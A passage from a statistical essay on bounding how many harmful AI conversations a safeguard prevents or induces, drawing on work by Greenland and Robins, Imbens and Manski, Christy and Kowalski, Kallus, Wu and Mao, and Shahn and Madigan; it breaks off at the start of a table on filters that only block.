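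Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, raise a different objection, which applies even if the exposure never prevents disease. An exposure can contribute to a case that would have occurred anyway, for example by making it occur earlier. They imagine a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, six in the last five years of that period.

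If the radiation caused mutations in six people and had no effect on the other 18, it contributed to 25% of the cases. But it may instead have brought every case forward by five years. Without it, the last six cases would have fallen outside the 20-year period, and the other 18 would have occurred later within it. The excess is still six cases, or 25%, but the radiation contributed to all 24. Greenland and Robins point out that larger numbers would not help distinguish these two explanations. A law that pays compensation only when the probability of causation exceeds one half would be biased against claimants if it used the excess to calculate that probability.

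A safeguard can delay harm in the same way. In the one-way population, 40 users have harmful conversations with or without the safeguard. Suppose that without it they get a harmful answer to their first message, but with it they get one only after rephrasing the request ten times. Running without the safeguard then contributed to all 120 harms, although the safeguard would have prevented only 80 of them.

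Greenland and Robins recommend the excess when the only question is whether an event happens by a certain time. That fits a trial that counts a conversation as harmful if it contains any harmful output. A developer who also cares about how long harm is delayed can compare the arms by the share of conversations that are already harmful after one message, after two, and so on. This comparison does not require knowing the outcome correlation.

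### What customers' own choices can add

A developer can sometimes tighten the bound of two thirds with data from outside the trial. Tian and Pearl show how to combine a randomised trial with records of what happened when people chose the exposure themselves.

Suppose business customers can switch the safeguard on or off, and their traffic is otherwise like the trial's. Out of every 100,000 conversations across all customers, 30 are harmful with the safeguard on and 60 are harmful with it off. The trial shows that 40 would be harmful if every customer had it on. Customers who already have it on account for 30 of those, which leaves 10 for the other customers. So at most 10 of the 60 would still be harmful with the safeguard on, and it would have prevented at least 50, or 83%.

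In the aspirin example of Dawid, Musio and Murtas, data of this kind raise the lower bound to 100%. In the trial, 12% of patients recover without aspirin. When people choose for themselves, 12% of them both take no aspirin and recover. This group accounts for everyone who would recover without the drug, so nobody who took it and recovered would have recovered without it.

The same data can also refute monotonicity, the assumption that the safeguard never induces harm. The average effect in a trial cannot do this when the safeguard helps overall. Under monotonicity, switching the safeguard on for some conversations and off for others must give a total between 40 harms, the number with everyone on, and 120, the number with everyone off. A total of 130 would mean that the safeguard induced harms for some of the customers who switched it on, unless sampling error or a difference in traffic explained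 the excess. The total here is 90, which is within the range, but a total within the range does not prove monotonicity.

### Sampling error in the share prevented

So far we have ignored sampling error in the two harm rates. The relative risk of 3 comes from counts of 120 and 40, and its 95% interval is about 2.1 to 4.3. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/120 + 1/40), or 0.18, so the smaller count contributes most of the uncertainty. At a relative risk of 2.1, the lower bound on the share of harms prevented falls from 67% to about 52%.

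That is barely more than half, and it would be 45% with half the traffic and counts of 60 and 20. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) covers how much data such bounds require. If the true relative risk is 3, a developer needs about 160,000 conversations per arm for an 80% chance of getting a 95% interval entirely above 2.

Litigation over benfluorex, a diabetes drug sold in France as Mediator, involved similar figures. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg describe a study of more than a million diabetic patients, in which those on the drug were 3.1 times as likely to go to hospital with heart valve disease (95% interval 2.4 to 4.0). Taken at face value, this means the probability that the drug caused a given patient's hospital stay was at least 68%, or at least 58% using the lower end of the interval. But unlike a developer's randomised trial, the study could be biased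 by other differences between patients, because nobody had assigned the drug at random and the adjustments for those differences were fairly crude.

Grading errors can matter more than sampling error here. The imperfect grader from the second section reduced the measured relative risk from 3 to 1.8, which lowered the estimated bound from 67% to 46%. A developer should therefore have people review the flags before making any claim about individual incidents.

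### An interval for the range or for the number itself

Sampling error also affects both ends of the range for prevented harms. The lower end, 80 per 100,000, has a standard error of 12.6, and the upper end, 120, has one of 11. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) explains the difference between the two ways to turn these into a 95% interval.

| Interval for prevented harms per 100,000 | Standard errors added at each end | Result |
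|---|---|---|
| No allowance for sampling error | 0 | 80 to 120 |
| Covers the whole range with 95% probability | 1.96 | 55 to 141 |
| Covers the true number with 95% probability | 1.645 | 59 to 138 |

The interval for the true number can be shorter because that number cannot be near both ends of the range. If the safeguard prevented 80 harms, which is near the lower end, the interval will miss that number only if the trial overestimates the lower end by a lot. The developer can therefore allow a 5% chance of error at each end instead of 2.5%.

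A developer reporting how many harms the safeguard prevented should use the interval for the number. The interval for the range is better for showing which populations fit the trial, because it has to include both the most and the least favourable ones at once. Both intervals are for wider traffic, with the trial's 200,000 conversations treated as a sample of it, and would be somewhat narrower for those conversations alone.

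The two kinds of interval are the same for the share of harms prevented. The upper end is fixed at 100%, so sampling error affects only the lower end, and 1.645 standard errors are enough for either kind. This raises the lower limit from 52% to 55%. For induced harms, the lower end is fixed at zero, and the 95% interval is 0 to about 50 per 100,000.

The shorter interval is unreliable when the range is narrow compared with the sampling error. If the safeguard left only 2 harmful conversations per 100,000, the range for prevented harms would be 118 to 120, and the true number would be close to both ends. An interval with 1.645 standard errors at each end could cover the true number only a little more than 90% of the time. Imbens and Manski correct this with a multiplier that rises smoothly from 1.645 to 1.96 as the range narrows. The multiplier would be about 1.88 here, but it stays at 1.645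 in the running example.

Stoye (2009), in *More on confidence intervals for partially identified parameters*, found that the correction requires the estimate of the range's width to become unusually precise as the width approaches zero, a condition Imbens and Manski had not noticed. Stoye also offers an interval that does not need this condition. A safeguard trial should satisfy the condition, because the width is the harm rate with the safeguard, and the sampling error of a rate shrinks as the rate approaches zero.

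With ten times the traffic and the same harm rates, the interval for the number of prevented harms would shrink from 59–138 to about 73–126. Even more traffic would bring it closer to 80–120, but would not make it narrower than that.

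## Can the trial's own counts reveal the correlation?

The trial's own counts show almost nothing about the correlation. Many statisticians and economists would say the counts show only the two harm rates, and nothing about how the outcomes are paired. A common reference for this view is Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997), *Making the Most out of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments*.

Christy and Kowalski disagree with the usual view, arguing that the counts contain some evidence about the particular units in the trial. They use this evidence to estimate how many of those units the treatment harmed. Chen and colleagues accept this exception but show that it has very little practical use. In the running example, the counts of 120 and 40 are only 1.22 times as likely if the safeguard induced no harms as if it induced 40 per 100,000.

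### The exception, with two conversations

The smallest example in Chen and colleagues has two units, here conversations, with one in each arm. Suppose first that one conversation would be harmful under both conditions and the other under neither. The trial then shows exactly one harmful conversation, whichever way the two are assigned.

Suppose instead that one conversation is a prevented harm and the other an induced harm. If the first goes to the arm without the safeguard, both conversations turn out harmful, and if the assignment is reversed, both turn out harmless. The trial therefore shows either two harmful conversations or none.

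Both populations have a harm rate of one half with and without the safeguard, yet they never produce the same result. The usual view is therefore wrong about a fixed set of units, though it holds for random samples from wider traffic. If half of all traffic is harmful under both conditions and half under neither, two randomly sampled conversations are equally likely to give any of the four possible results. The same is true if half of all traffic is prevented harms and half is induced ones.

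Chen and colleagues prove that the exception holds for a fixed population of any size. Let h0 and h1 be the numbers of harmful conversations in the arms without and with the safeguard. As before, S0 and S1 are the numbers of all N conversations that would be harmful under each condition. The number that are harmful under both is

B = S0 × S1 − (average of h0 × h1) × N(N − 1) / (N0 × N1)

where the average is over all possible assignments. In the first two-conversation population, h0 × h1 is always 0, so B = 1. In the second, it is 1 half the time, so B = 1 − ½ × 2 = 0. The other three type counts follow from B and the harm rates. Statisticians say that the type counts are "identified", meaning that no two populations produce the same distribution of results.

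The formula works because a conversation that is harmful under both conditions is counted in whichever arm it is assigned to, and therefore not in the other. The more such conversations there are, the more the two counts move in opposite directions from one assignment to the next. Across all assignments, the correlation between the two counts is exactly −ρ, where ρ is the outcome correlation. This gives −0.58 in the one-way population and about zero in the two-way population.

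If a developer could repeat the random assignment about 20 times on the same 200,000 conversations, they could usually tell these two populations apart. But the developer gets only one assignment, and the single pair of counts it produces is not enough to estimate a correlation.

### An urn with four kinds of ball

The observed counts may still be more probable under some populations than others. The likelihood of a population is the probability that random assignment would produce those counts if that population were the true one. To calculate it, we can treat the conversations as balls in an urn, with a different colour for each of the four types. The developer draws N1 balls without replacement for the safeguarded arm, and the rest go to the other arm.

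Suppose that j of the balls in the safeguarded arm are of the "harmful under both" type. The observed counts then determine how many of every other colour are there. Adding up the possibilities gives

likelihood = Σ (B choose j) × (I choose h1 − j) × (P choose B + P − h0 − j) × (C choose N1 − h1 + h0 − B − P + j) / (N choose N1)

where the sum is over all possible values of j. The statistician J. B. Copas derived this expression in *Randomization Models for the Matched and Unmatched 2 × 2 Tables* (1973).

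Christy and Kowalski apply it to the six smokers from the first section. The doctor has 20 ways to choose which three to offer the payment. If the payment would help two patients and deter none, 8 of the 20 choices produce the observed result. If it would help three and deter one, 6 do. If it would help four and deter two, 12 do, because the doctor can pick two of the four helped patients in six ways and one of the two deterred patients in two ways. So of the three populations, the most likely is the one in which the payment deters the most patients.

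In the running example, the likelihood hardly changes with the number of induced harms.

| Induced harms in the whole trial | Outcome correlation | Probability of exactly 120 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.56% |
| 40 | 0.29 | 0.48% |
| 80 | about 0 | 0.46% |

Someone who gave the one-way and two-way populations even odds before the trial should give the one-way population a probability of 55% afterwards.

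In a large trial, the probabilities of the possible results form an approximately normal surface. Its centre and its spread along each axis depend only on the two harm rates, and the pairing of outcomes affects only the correlation, ρ. The surface's height at the centre is proportional to 1/√(1 − ρ²), so it is greatest for the population whose correlation is furthest from zero. With the harm rates fixed, that population is at one end of the Fréchet bounds.

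Copas used this approximation to argue that the most likely population would always have either the fewest or the most opposite effects that the rates allow. This was an early warning about using the likelihood to count induced harms, because an estimate that always falls at one end of the range will be wrong whenever the true number is between the two ends.

### Christy and Kowalski's rule

Copas used the likelihood to test hypotheses about average effects. Christy and Kowalski use it to estimate all four type counts. They calculate the likelihood of every possible population and choose the one with the highest likelihood. They apply this method to two published experiments.

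The first trial, from 2015, offered half of 612 pregnant smokers a payment for quitting. Of the 306 women offered the payment, 69 quit, compared with 26 of the other 306. The payment could have deterred some women by crowding out their own reasons for quitting. The rule estimates that the payment would make 86 of the 612 women quit and deter none.

For the second, from 2003, researchers asked 115 people online whether they would be organ donors. Of the 61 who would be donors unless they opted out, 50 agreed, compared with 23 of the 54 who had to opt in. Under the rule, the opt-out default would win over an estimated 66 of the 115 people and put off an estimated 21, perhaps because they resent being steered. The average effect alone would also be consistent with 45 people won over and none put off.

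The evidence for those 21 people is weak. The population chosen by the rule would produce the observed result in 3.4% of random assignments, compared with 3.1% for the population with nobody put off. Christy and Kowalski acknowledge this weakness and report wide 95% credible sets, which are ranges of plausible values for someone who began by considering every population equally likely. The range for the number of women deterred is 0 to 71. The range for the number of people put off by the default is 0 to 34, which includes every value logically consistent with the data, since only the 11 people who declined under opt-out and the 23 who agreed under opt-in could be of this type.

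The rule is optimal if every population is equally likely beforehand and only an exactly correct answer counts. By that standard, in trials of 200 people, it does 1.79 times as well as choosing at random within the estimated Fréchet bounds. But a trial of 200 with equal arms has 10,201 possible results and 1,373,301 possible populations, so any rule that assigns one population to each result must be right less than 1% of the time.

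The estimates also depend heavily on how one scores errors. If large errors count for more than small ones, as they would for most people who want to know how many were harmed, the best estimate is the average over all populations, weighted by their posterior probability. When Christy and Kowalski calculate this average, the estimated number of women deterred rises from 0 to 27, and the estimated number of people put off by the default falls from 21 to 11. Both new estimates are almost exactly halfway between the Fréchet bounds, which are 0 to 52 and 0 to 21. Someone who thought the data contained no information about the pairing would have put them in roughly the same place.

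### Why tests of monotonicity have so little power

Chen and colleagues ask how well any method could detect a violation of monotonicity from a single assignment. A test's size is its highest chance of rejecting monotonicity when monotonicity is true. Its power against a population that violates monotonicity is its chance of rejecting monotonicity for that population. A test that ignored the data and rejected at random 5% of the time would have a size and power of 5%.

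They prove that the average power of any test around any such population is at most 2.51 times its size, or 12.6% for a 5% test. The proof starts with the two-way population and generates neighbours by drawing 200,000 conversations at random in its proportions. This is the sampling view, so the distribution of the observed counts, averaged over these draws, depends only on the two harm rates. Draws in the proportions of the one-way population have the same harm rates and therefore give the same distribution of counts. Every population drawn that way satisfies monotonicity, so a 5% test rejects at most 5% of the time. Because the distribution of counts is the same, the test also rejects at most 5% of the time, on average, across the neighbours of the two-way population.

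The bound is higher than 5% only because some of the neighbours may satisfy monotonicity, which allows a higher rejection rate among the rest. The bound is highest when the original population has just one prevented harm and one induced harm. Only about 40% of its neighbours violate monotonicity, so the bound is about 12.5% (5% divided by 0.4). In a population of 100 with at least five units of each kind, the bound falls to 5.06%. For the two-way population, which has 80 induced harms in the whole trial, it is indistinguishable from 5%, so on average a developer would do as well by ignoring the counts and rejecting at random.

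Some tests do better against one specific population. For a trial with 30 units and equal arms, Chen and colleagues computed the most powerful 5% test against each of the 4,495 populations that violate monotonicity. Only 53 of these tests had power above 15%. The highest power was 31%, against a population that in a safeguard trial would have 18 units where the safeguard prevents harm and 12 where it induces harm.

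That test, the best one against 18 prevented harms and 12 induced ones, never rejects when there are 17 and 13. If the safeguard changes every unit's outcome, the difference between the two harm counts is the same in every assignment. It is 3 with 18 and 12, and 2 with 17 and 13. The test rejects only for results with a difference of 3, so it would be useful only to someone who suspected exactly 18 and 12.

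### Beliefs that the data cannot change

The limits also apply to Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior belief about the population and updates it using the likelihood. Chen and colleagues show that, under some priors, no trial result would change the belief about monotonicity.

Suppose again that there are two conversations. A developer assigns probability one half to one being harmful only without the safeguard (a prevented harm) and the other only with it (an induced harm), one quarter to both being harmful either way, and one quarter to both being harmless either way. Only the first possibility violates monotonicity. Whether or not monotonicity holds, the trial is equally likely to show two harmful conversations or none, so after seeing the result the developer will consider monotonicity exactly as likely as before.

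The general construction works for any even number of units. With an odd number, learning cannot be ruled out entirely, but the amount of updating shrinks exponentially as the trial grows. The even case implies that any procedure for deciding whether monotonicity holds does no better than guessing for at least one population.

Estimating how many units have effects in the opposite direction is no easier. Chen and colleagues turn Copas's approximation into a theorem about the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the estimate Christy and Kowalski's rule gives. In large trials, this estimate approaches the lower Fréchet bound, with no opposite effects, if both outcome rates are on the same side of 50%, and the upper bound if they are on different sides. The two applications fit this pattern. With quitting rates of 8% and 23%, the estimate was that the payment deterred nobody. With donor rates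 of 43% and 82%, the estimated number of opposite effects was the largest the Fréchet bounds allow.

If a treatment raises the success rate by more than 50 percentage points, the two rates must be on different sides of one half. Oddly, this large average benefit is enough to make anyone using the rule in a large trial conclude that the treatment harms some people.

For safeguards, the error is falsely reassuring. Harm rates on ordinary traffic are far below one half, so the rule will estimate that the safeguard induced no harms. In the running example, it would almost always give this estimate even if the two-way population were the true one. Christy and Kowalski describe a similar failure in a trial of 50 people, 8 of whom the treatment would put off. Given the most probable result of that trial, the rule estimates that the treatment would put off nobody.

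### What remains in dispute

The two sides agree that, for a fixed population, the likelihood varies with the number of people harmed and that the evidence it provides is weak. They disagree about whether evidence this weak is worth using.

Christy and Kowalski say they offer a decision rule, not a test of monotonicity. Someone like the doctor has to act on some belief about the patients, and a conventional test, which puts the burden of proof on one side, can discard weak evidence that would still improve the decision. They also reply that priors that never update are rare. In the example of six smokers, the priors that Chen and colleagues construct allow only 7 of the 84 possible populations. Those priors rule out an odd number of quitters, although three of the six patients did quit. Christy and Kowalski prove that priors that never update have measure zero among all possible priors, so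 a prior picked at random would almost certainly update.

This reply shows that most people would learn something, but not that they would learn much. It is hard to think of a decision about a safeguard that should depend on the move from 50% to 55% in the running example. The bound on average power does not rely on unusual priors. Chen and colleagues have the stronger case, at least for large trials with rare harms. A developer should not present a maximum-likelihood estimate of zero induced harms as evidence that the safeguard induced none.

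### Future traffic

The likelihood provides evidence only about the conversations in the trial. A developer deciding whether to keep a safeguard usually cares more about future conversations, and treats the trial as a sample of that wider traffic. The probability of observing counts of exactly 120 and 40 is then 0.23% under the one-way proportions, the two-way proportions, and any proportions in between.

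The information disappears because sampling adds a second source of chance. If the trial happens to include unusually many conversations that are harmful under both conditions, both counts tend to rise. In the one-way population, this effect exactly offsets the tendency of random assignment to move the counts in opposite directions, so the two counts are independent whatever the outcome correlation is. For future traffic, the trial's counts therefore give no information about induced harms beyond the Fréchet bounds.

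Christy and Kowalski note that the counts still carry some information about the correlation if the trial draws its units without replacement from a finite population. This could apply to a developer who ran the trial on part of a month's traffic and wants to know what the safeguard would have done across the whole month. But if the trial covered a tenth of that month's conversations, the counts would be only about 1.0005 times as likely under the one-way proportions as under the two-way ones.

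## Can information about prompts and users narrow the bounds?

In the running example, the safeguard induced between 0 and 40 harms per 100,000 conversations, and the trial's counts cannot narrow that range. But the developer also knows the topic and language of each conversation's first prompt, the age of the account and whether the user has had requests flagged before. This information can sometimes prove that a safeguard induced harms, but it rarely lowers the maximum of 40, because that requires finding prompts that are almost certain to get a harmful response. With a further assumption about how the safeguard works, the developer can replace the range with a single number, but a small error in the assumption can change that number a lot.

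### Bounds within groups

Let x be what the developer knows about a conversation before assigning it to an arm, and let p0(x) and p1(x) be the harm rates without and with the safeguard among conversations with the same x. Kallus applies the Fréchet bounds within each such group and averages the results. The share of conversations with an induced harm then lies between

average of max(0, p1(x) − p0(x))

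and

average of min(p1(x), 1 − p0(x))

where each group counts in proportion to its share of the traffic. Kallus proves that these bounds are sharp.

Information used to narrow the bounds must predate the safeguard's effects. The first prompt does, but the length of the conversation does not, because a refusal can end a conversation early.

Kallus proves that the distance between the two bounds is the average of the smallest of p0(x), p1(x), 1 − p0(x) and 1 − p1(x). It shrinks to zero only if, in every group, at least one of the two systems always gives the same result. As Kallus makes x a better predictor of the outcomes in a simulation, the bounds on the share of people harmed move from 0% and 50% and converge on 25%.

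### When the safeguard makes one group worse off

The lower bound on induced harms rises above zero if the safeguard increases the harm rate in any group. Suppose 2,000 of every 100,000 conversations are about medication, and a system prompt that asks for detailed safety warnings raises the number of harmful conversations among them from 5 to 15. In the other 98,000, the number falls from 115 to 25. The totals are still 120 and 40, but the safeguard must have induced at least 10 harms, and so prevented at least 90. Monotonicity is therefore false for this safeguard, even though the totals are consistent with it.

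Kallus finds the same pattern in data from a French experiment on helping unemployed people back to work. The experiment compared standard benefits, publicly run counselling and privately run counselling, and measured whether people had a job within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling slightly raises the average re-employment rate, so the overall rates are compatible with the move harming nobody. The same is true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling.

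When Kallus adds the participants' background characteristics, the lower bound on the share harmed becomes positive for all three changes, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people would therefore have stayed unemployed because of a change that helped on average. The range remains wide, with lower bounds of at most about 6% and upper bounds of roughly 22% to 26% in Kallus's plot.

Sampling error can easily create a false lower bound. If the safeguard had no effect on 20 harmful conversations about medication, at least 15 of them would still be in the safeguarded arm about one time in 50. A developer who checks 50 such topics should expect about one split this uneven by chance. Finer groups make the problem worse. If no group contains more than one harmful conversation, each of the 40 in the safeguarded arm is in a group where the safeguard seems to have raised the harm rate, so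 a naive calculation would count all 40 as induced by the safeguard.

Kallus avoids this by splitting the data, using one part to find the groups the safeguard seems to harm and the other to measure how much the harm rate rises in those groups. If the developer picks the wrong groups, the measured rise will on average be too small, so the lower bound will still be valid but less informative.

A positive lower bound does not identify the conversations the safeguard made harmful. Kallus suggests starting with the groups that do worse on average. For this safeguard, that would mean reading the 15 harmful conversations about medication.

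### Why the upper bound rarely moves

The upper bound for a group is the smaller of p1(x) and 1 − p0(x). The average of these group bounds differs from the overall bound only if 1 − p0(x) is smaller in some group, meaning that p0(x) and p1(x) add up to more than 1 there. In all other groups the bound is p1(x), and the average of p1(x) over all groups is the overall harm rate with the safeguard, 40 per 100,000.

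Ordinary labels are far too imprecise to narrow the bounds. If the safeguard cuts the harm rate to a third in every group, the rates with and without it add up to more than 1 only in groups where the rate without it is above 75%, which is more than 600 times the average. Even if 1% of accounts produced all the harmful conversations, the harm rates for those accounts would be only 12% without the safeguard and 4% with it.

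The table shows four ways to concentrate the same 120 and 40 harmful conversations in a group of risky prompts, with no harm anywhere else.

| Share of prompts that are risky | Their harm rates without and with the safeguard | Most induced harms per 100,000 | Most if the correlation is not negative within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12% and 0.04% | 40 | 39.95 |
| 1% | 12% and 4% | 40 | 35 |
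| 0.2% (case A) | 60% and 20% | 40 | 16 |
| 0.133% (case B) | 90% and 30% | 13 | 4 |

In case A, 200 of every 100,000 prompts are risky. Without the safeguard, 80 of these get a harmless response, so the safeguard could have induced all 40 harms in the safeguarded arm. In case B, 133 of every 100,000 prompts are risky, and only 13 of these get a harmless response without the safeguard, so the safeguard could have induced at most 13 harms.

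The difference matters to individual users. The overall harm rates were consistent with the safeguard having caused every harmful response in its arm. In case B, the chance that it caused a randomly chosen harmful response in that arm is at most a third.

But case B requires a label that picks out about one prompt in 750 and is correct for 90% of those it picks. Topic labels and account histories will rarely do this, though a developer might get closer by estimating each prompt's risk from many generated responses. The label's apparent accuracy also depends on the grader. The grader's false alarms on the risky prompts make p0(x) look too high, which can push the upper bound below the true number of induced harms.

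### Ruling out negative correlations within groups

The last column of the table adds the assumption, from *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), that the two potential outcomes are not negatively correlated within any group. The upper bound on induced harms is then the average of p1(x) × (1 − p0(x)).

This assumption barely mattered for all traffic together, but it lowers the limit to 16 in case A, where 60% of the risky prompts get a harmful response without the safeguard. So a label can be useful even if it leaves Kallus's upper bound unchanged.

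Wu and colleagues illustrate this with 5,735 critically ill patients, of whom 2,184 had a catheter passed into the artery leading to the lungs. The procedure was not assigned at random, so they adjust for 72 patient characteristics. They estimate that it raised the 30-day death rate by 5.5 percentage points, and that between 7.4% and 29.0% of patients would have survived only without it. Ruling out negative correlations lowers the upper limit to 20.7%.

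The assumption remains plausible within a group of risky prompts, because a cleverly worded request should be more likely than a clumsy one to get a harmful answer from either system. But it can fail if a label mixes different kinds of prompt. Suppose case A's 200 risky prompts consist of 160 blunt requests and 40 indirect ones. The safeguard stops every harmful answer to the blunt requests, but its added warnings make the answer to every indirect request harmful, whereas the unprotected system answers those safely. The group's harm rates are still 60% without the safeguard and 20% with it, yet the safeguard induced 40 harms, more than the maximum of 16 that the assumption allows.

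A developer can also try a range of correlations. Wu and colleagues show that the share of induced harms in a group is

p1(x) × (1 − p0(x)) − ρ(x) × √[p0(x)(1 − p0(x)) p1(x)(1 − p1(x))]

where ρ(x) is the outcome correlation within the group. For case A, this works out at about 16 − 39ρ induced harms per 100,000. If the developer is confident that the correlation among risky prompts is between 0.1 and 0.3, the safeguard induced between 4 and 12. The lower limit is above zero even though the safeguard reduces harm on average in every group. Wu and colleagues call this paradoxical, but it simply reflects the assumption that the correlation is well below its maximum, which is 0.41 in case A. An assumed ceiling on the correlation is an assumption that some harms were induced, so it needs as much evidence as monotonicity does.

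### Using what the developer knows about the safeguard

Information about prompts is more useful when the developer knows that the safeguard works differently on different topics. Suppose that in conversations about weapons, the safeguard can only delete answers, but on all other topics it adds instructions that can change any response. Then it cannot induce harm in the weapons conversations. If 30 of the 40 harmful conversations in the safeguarded arm are about weapons, the safeguard induced at most 10 harms.

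Koch and Imai give a general test for whether ruling out certain types of unit lets the trial determine how many units belong to each remaining type. The test uses a matrix with one row and one column for each remaining type. Each entry is the number of conditions under which the row's type and the column's type have the same outcome. The trial determines all the type counts if and only if this matrix is invertible. When outcomes are classed as harmful or harmless, ruling out any one of the four types is enough. The test also works within groups, so the developer can rule out a different type for each topic.

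Monotonicity is not enough if the grader uses three levels, such as harmless, mildly harmful and seriously harmful, because six types remain and a trial with two arms can determine at most five. The developer would also have to assume that the safeguard never lowers severity by more than one level, even though they would want it to turn seriously harmful outputs into harmless ones.

### From a range to a single number

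*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) reviews the assumptions that researchers use to identify or bound the shares of people a treatment helps and harms. These include monotonicity, independence of the potential outcomes, and a known association between them. The review also covers combining several data sets.

Wu and Mao (2025) take the last of these approaches in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, combining trials of the same treatment in populations with different untreated outcome rates. Their main assumption is that once we know a unit's untreated outcome, Y(0), knowing which trial it was in does not help predict its treated outcome, Y(1). Some trials may have more high-risk people than others, but the treatment must act the same way across trials on people with the same Y(0).

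Shahn and Madigan point out that groups within a single trial can play the same role. A developer could use topics, provided that topic predicts Y(0) but does not help predict Y(1) once Y(0) is known. The harm rates in each topic then satisfy

p1(topic) = a × (1 − p0(topic)) + b × p0(topic)

where a is the chance that the safeguard makes an otherwise harmless conversation harmful, and b is the chance that an otherwise harmful conversation stays harmful. Both are the same for every topic, so two topics with different harm rates give two equations for two unknowns. Splitting one topic at random would not help, because both halves would have the same harm rates and give the same equation twice.

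Suppose half the traffic is about a riskier topic and half about a safer one.

| Harmful per 100,000 conversations | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier topic | 200 | 65 |
| Safer topic | 40 | 15 |
| Average | 120 | 40 |

Without the safeguard, the riskier topic has 160 more harms than the safer one. With it, the difference is 50, so the safeguard leaves 50/160, or about 31%, of would-be harms in place. The safer topic has 40 harms without the safeguard, of which 12.5 would remain, but 15 conversations are harmful with it, so the other 2.5 must be induced harms. The same calculation for the riskier topic gives 62.5 remaining harms and again 2.5 induced ones. Overall, the safeguard induced about 2.5 harms per 100,000 and prevented about 82.5, and the outcome correlation is 0.54.

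On a graph of p1 against p0, a straight line through the points for the two topics meets the vertical axis at a height roughly equal to the number of induced harms. Even a small error in the harm rates can change that height a lot. In a trial the size of the running example, the estimate of 2.5 would have a standard error of about 8, so the data would be compatible with any value from 0 to about 19. Distinguishing 2.5 from zero would take more than eight million conversations.

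Wu and Mao's own estimates are also imprecise, even though the outcomes they study are common. They combine ten trials of chemotherapy for colon cancer, with 9,102 patients. Among patients who would have died within five years without chemotherapy, they estimate that 27.5% would survive with it (95% interval 6% to 49%). Among those who would have survived without it, they estimate that 5.4% would die with it (95% interval from below zero to 15%).

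With three or more groups, the assumption can be partly tested, because all the points should lie on one line. The colon cancer trials passed this test (p = 0.33), but Wu and Mao warn that passing may only mean the test lacks power. Safeguards pose a further problem, because one that induces no harm but works less well on safer topics can produce exactly the same line.

### How equal must the catch rates be?

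The assumption is most plausible for an output filter that catches the same share of harmful responses whatever the topic. Once Y(0) is known, the topic then gives no further information about Y(1). But a filter that can only delete responses induces no harm, so the developer does not need the method. System prompts and new model versions can induce harm, and there is less reason to expect their catch rates to be equal across topics.

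Shahn and Madigan explain why the assumption rarely holds exactly by using a model from epidemiology, in which an outcome occurs when all the ingredients of some sufficient cause are present. Suppose a harmful response requires a dangerous subject and a wording that gets past the AI model's training. The topic helps predict whether the subject is dangerous. If the safeguard changes how the AI model handles dangerous subjects, the topic will usually also help predict the result with the safeguard, even when Y(0) is known.

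Suppose instead that the safeguard changes only which wordings get past the model. Among conversations that are harmless without the safeguard, those in the riskier topic often had a dangerous subject and were harmless only because their wording did not get past the model. The safeguard could let that wording through and make the response harmful. Conversations in the safer topic more often had an innocuous subject, so no wording would have made the response harmful. Topic therefore still predicts Y(1) among conversations with the same Y(0).

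One of the exceptions they describe is a free transit pass for patients with medical appointments. Without the pass, low-income patients may miss appointments because they cannot afford to travel. The pass removes that obstacle for everyone, so income may no longer predict who attends. A safeguard would have to remove the differences between topics in a similar way.

Shahn and Madigan expect most violations to be small and propose a sensitivity analysis to measure their effect. The analyst chooses how far the probabilities a and b in each group depart from their common values, solves the equations again, and repeats this over a plausible range of departures. The next table shows the results for the two topics when the catch rate can differ between them but the rate of induced harm is the same.

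| Catch rate, riskier topic | Catch rate, safer topic | Induced harms per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 67.5% | 62.5% | 0 |
| 68.8% | 68.8% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 75% | 5 |
| 72.5% | 87.5% | 10 |

Every row fits the observed harm rates exactly. A five-percentage-point difference in the catch rate can eliminate or double the induced harms, and few developers know their catch rates that precisely.

The estimate is even more sensitive to differences in the rate of induced harm. If the safeguard induced 20 harms per 100,000 conversations in the riskier topic and 6 in the safer one, with a catch rate of 77.5% in both, the observed rates would again be the same. The true average would be 13 induced harms per 100,000 instead of 2.5, because of a difference between the topics of only 0.014 percentage points. Differences this small would hardly matter for a common outcome, but they can largely determine the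 estimate for a rare one. A safeguard also seems likely to induce more harms in topics where the model is already more prone to harmful responses.

### Did reminders stop anyone from voting?

Shahn and Madigan test their method on a large field experiment that sent some American households mailings encouraging them to vote in a 2006 primary election. The mailings raised turnout on average, but they might also have discouraged some people from voting. Counting those people is the same problem as counting induced harms.

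Shahn and Madigan first applied the simple version of the method, comparing men with women, then older people with younger people, and then people who had voted in earlier elections with people who had not. Each comparison gave an impossible estimate, a probability above 1 of voting after a mailing among people who would have voted anyway. For a safeguard, the equivalent would be a negative number of induced harms. They take this as a sign that the assumption fails without further adjustment.

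They then divided people into four groups by age and sex, and adjusted for each person's predicted turnout, based on their voting history, household size and past turnout in their area. The assumption then has to hold only among people with the same predicted turnout. The estimated probability of voting after a mailing was 1.00 for people who would have voted without one and 0.054 for people who would not. If these estimates are accurate, the mailings deterred nobody and persuaded about one in 19 of those who would otherwise not have voted.

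This is weak evidence that the mailings deterred nobody. An estimate at the edge of the possible range invalidates the usual confidence intervals, so Shahn and Madigan interpret only the point estimates. The adjusted version also uses a logistic curve, which cannot give a probability above 1, so an estimate of 1.00 may hide the same failure that was visible in the simple version. A developer who used this method and estimated zero induced harms would have similar reasons to distrust the result, and would have far fewer harmful conversations to work with than the experiment had voters.

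## Can replaying the same prompts measure the correlation?

Replaying prompts can measure part of the correlation. A developer can copy a conversation and have both systems answer the same message, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. This shows to what extent the two systems produce harmful outputs on the same prompts. The rest of the correlation comes from randomness in how a language model picks its words. The size of this part depends on whether the two systems use the same random numbers, which is partly the analyst's choice.

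### Filters that only block

If the safeguard is a filter that can only block finished responses, the developer does not need a second response. In the arm without the safeguard, the software runs the filter on each response, logs the response and whether the filter would have blocked it, then sends the response to the user either way. The log therefore contains that response's outcomes both with and without the safeguard.

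| Draft | Filter's verdict | Y(0) | Y(1) | Type |
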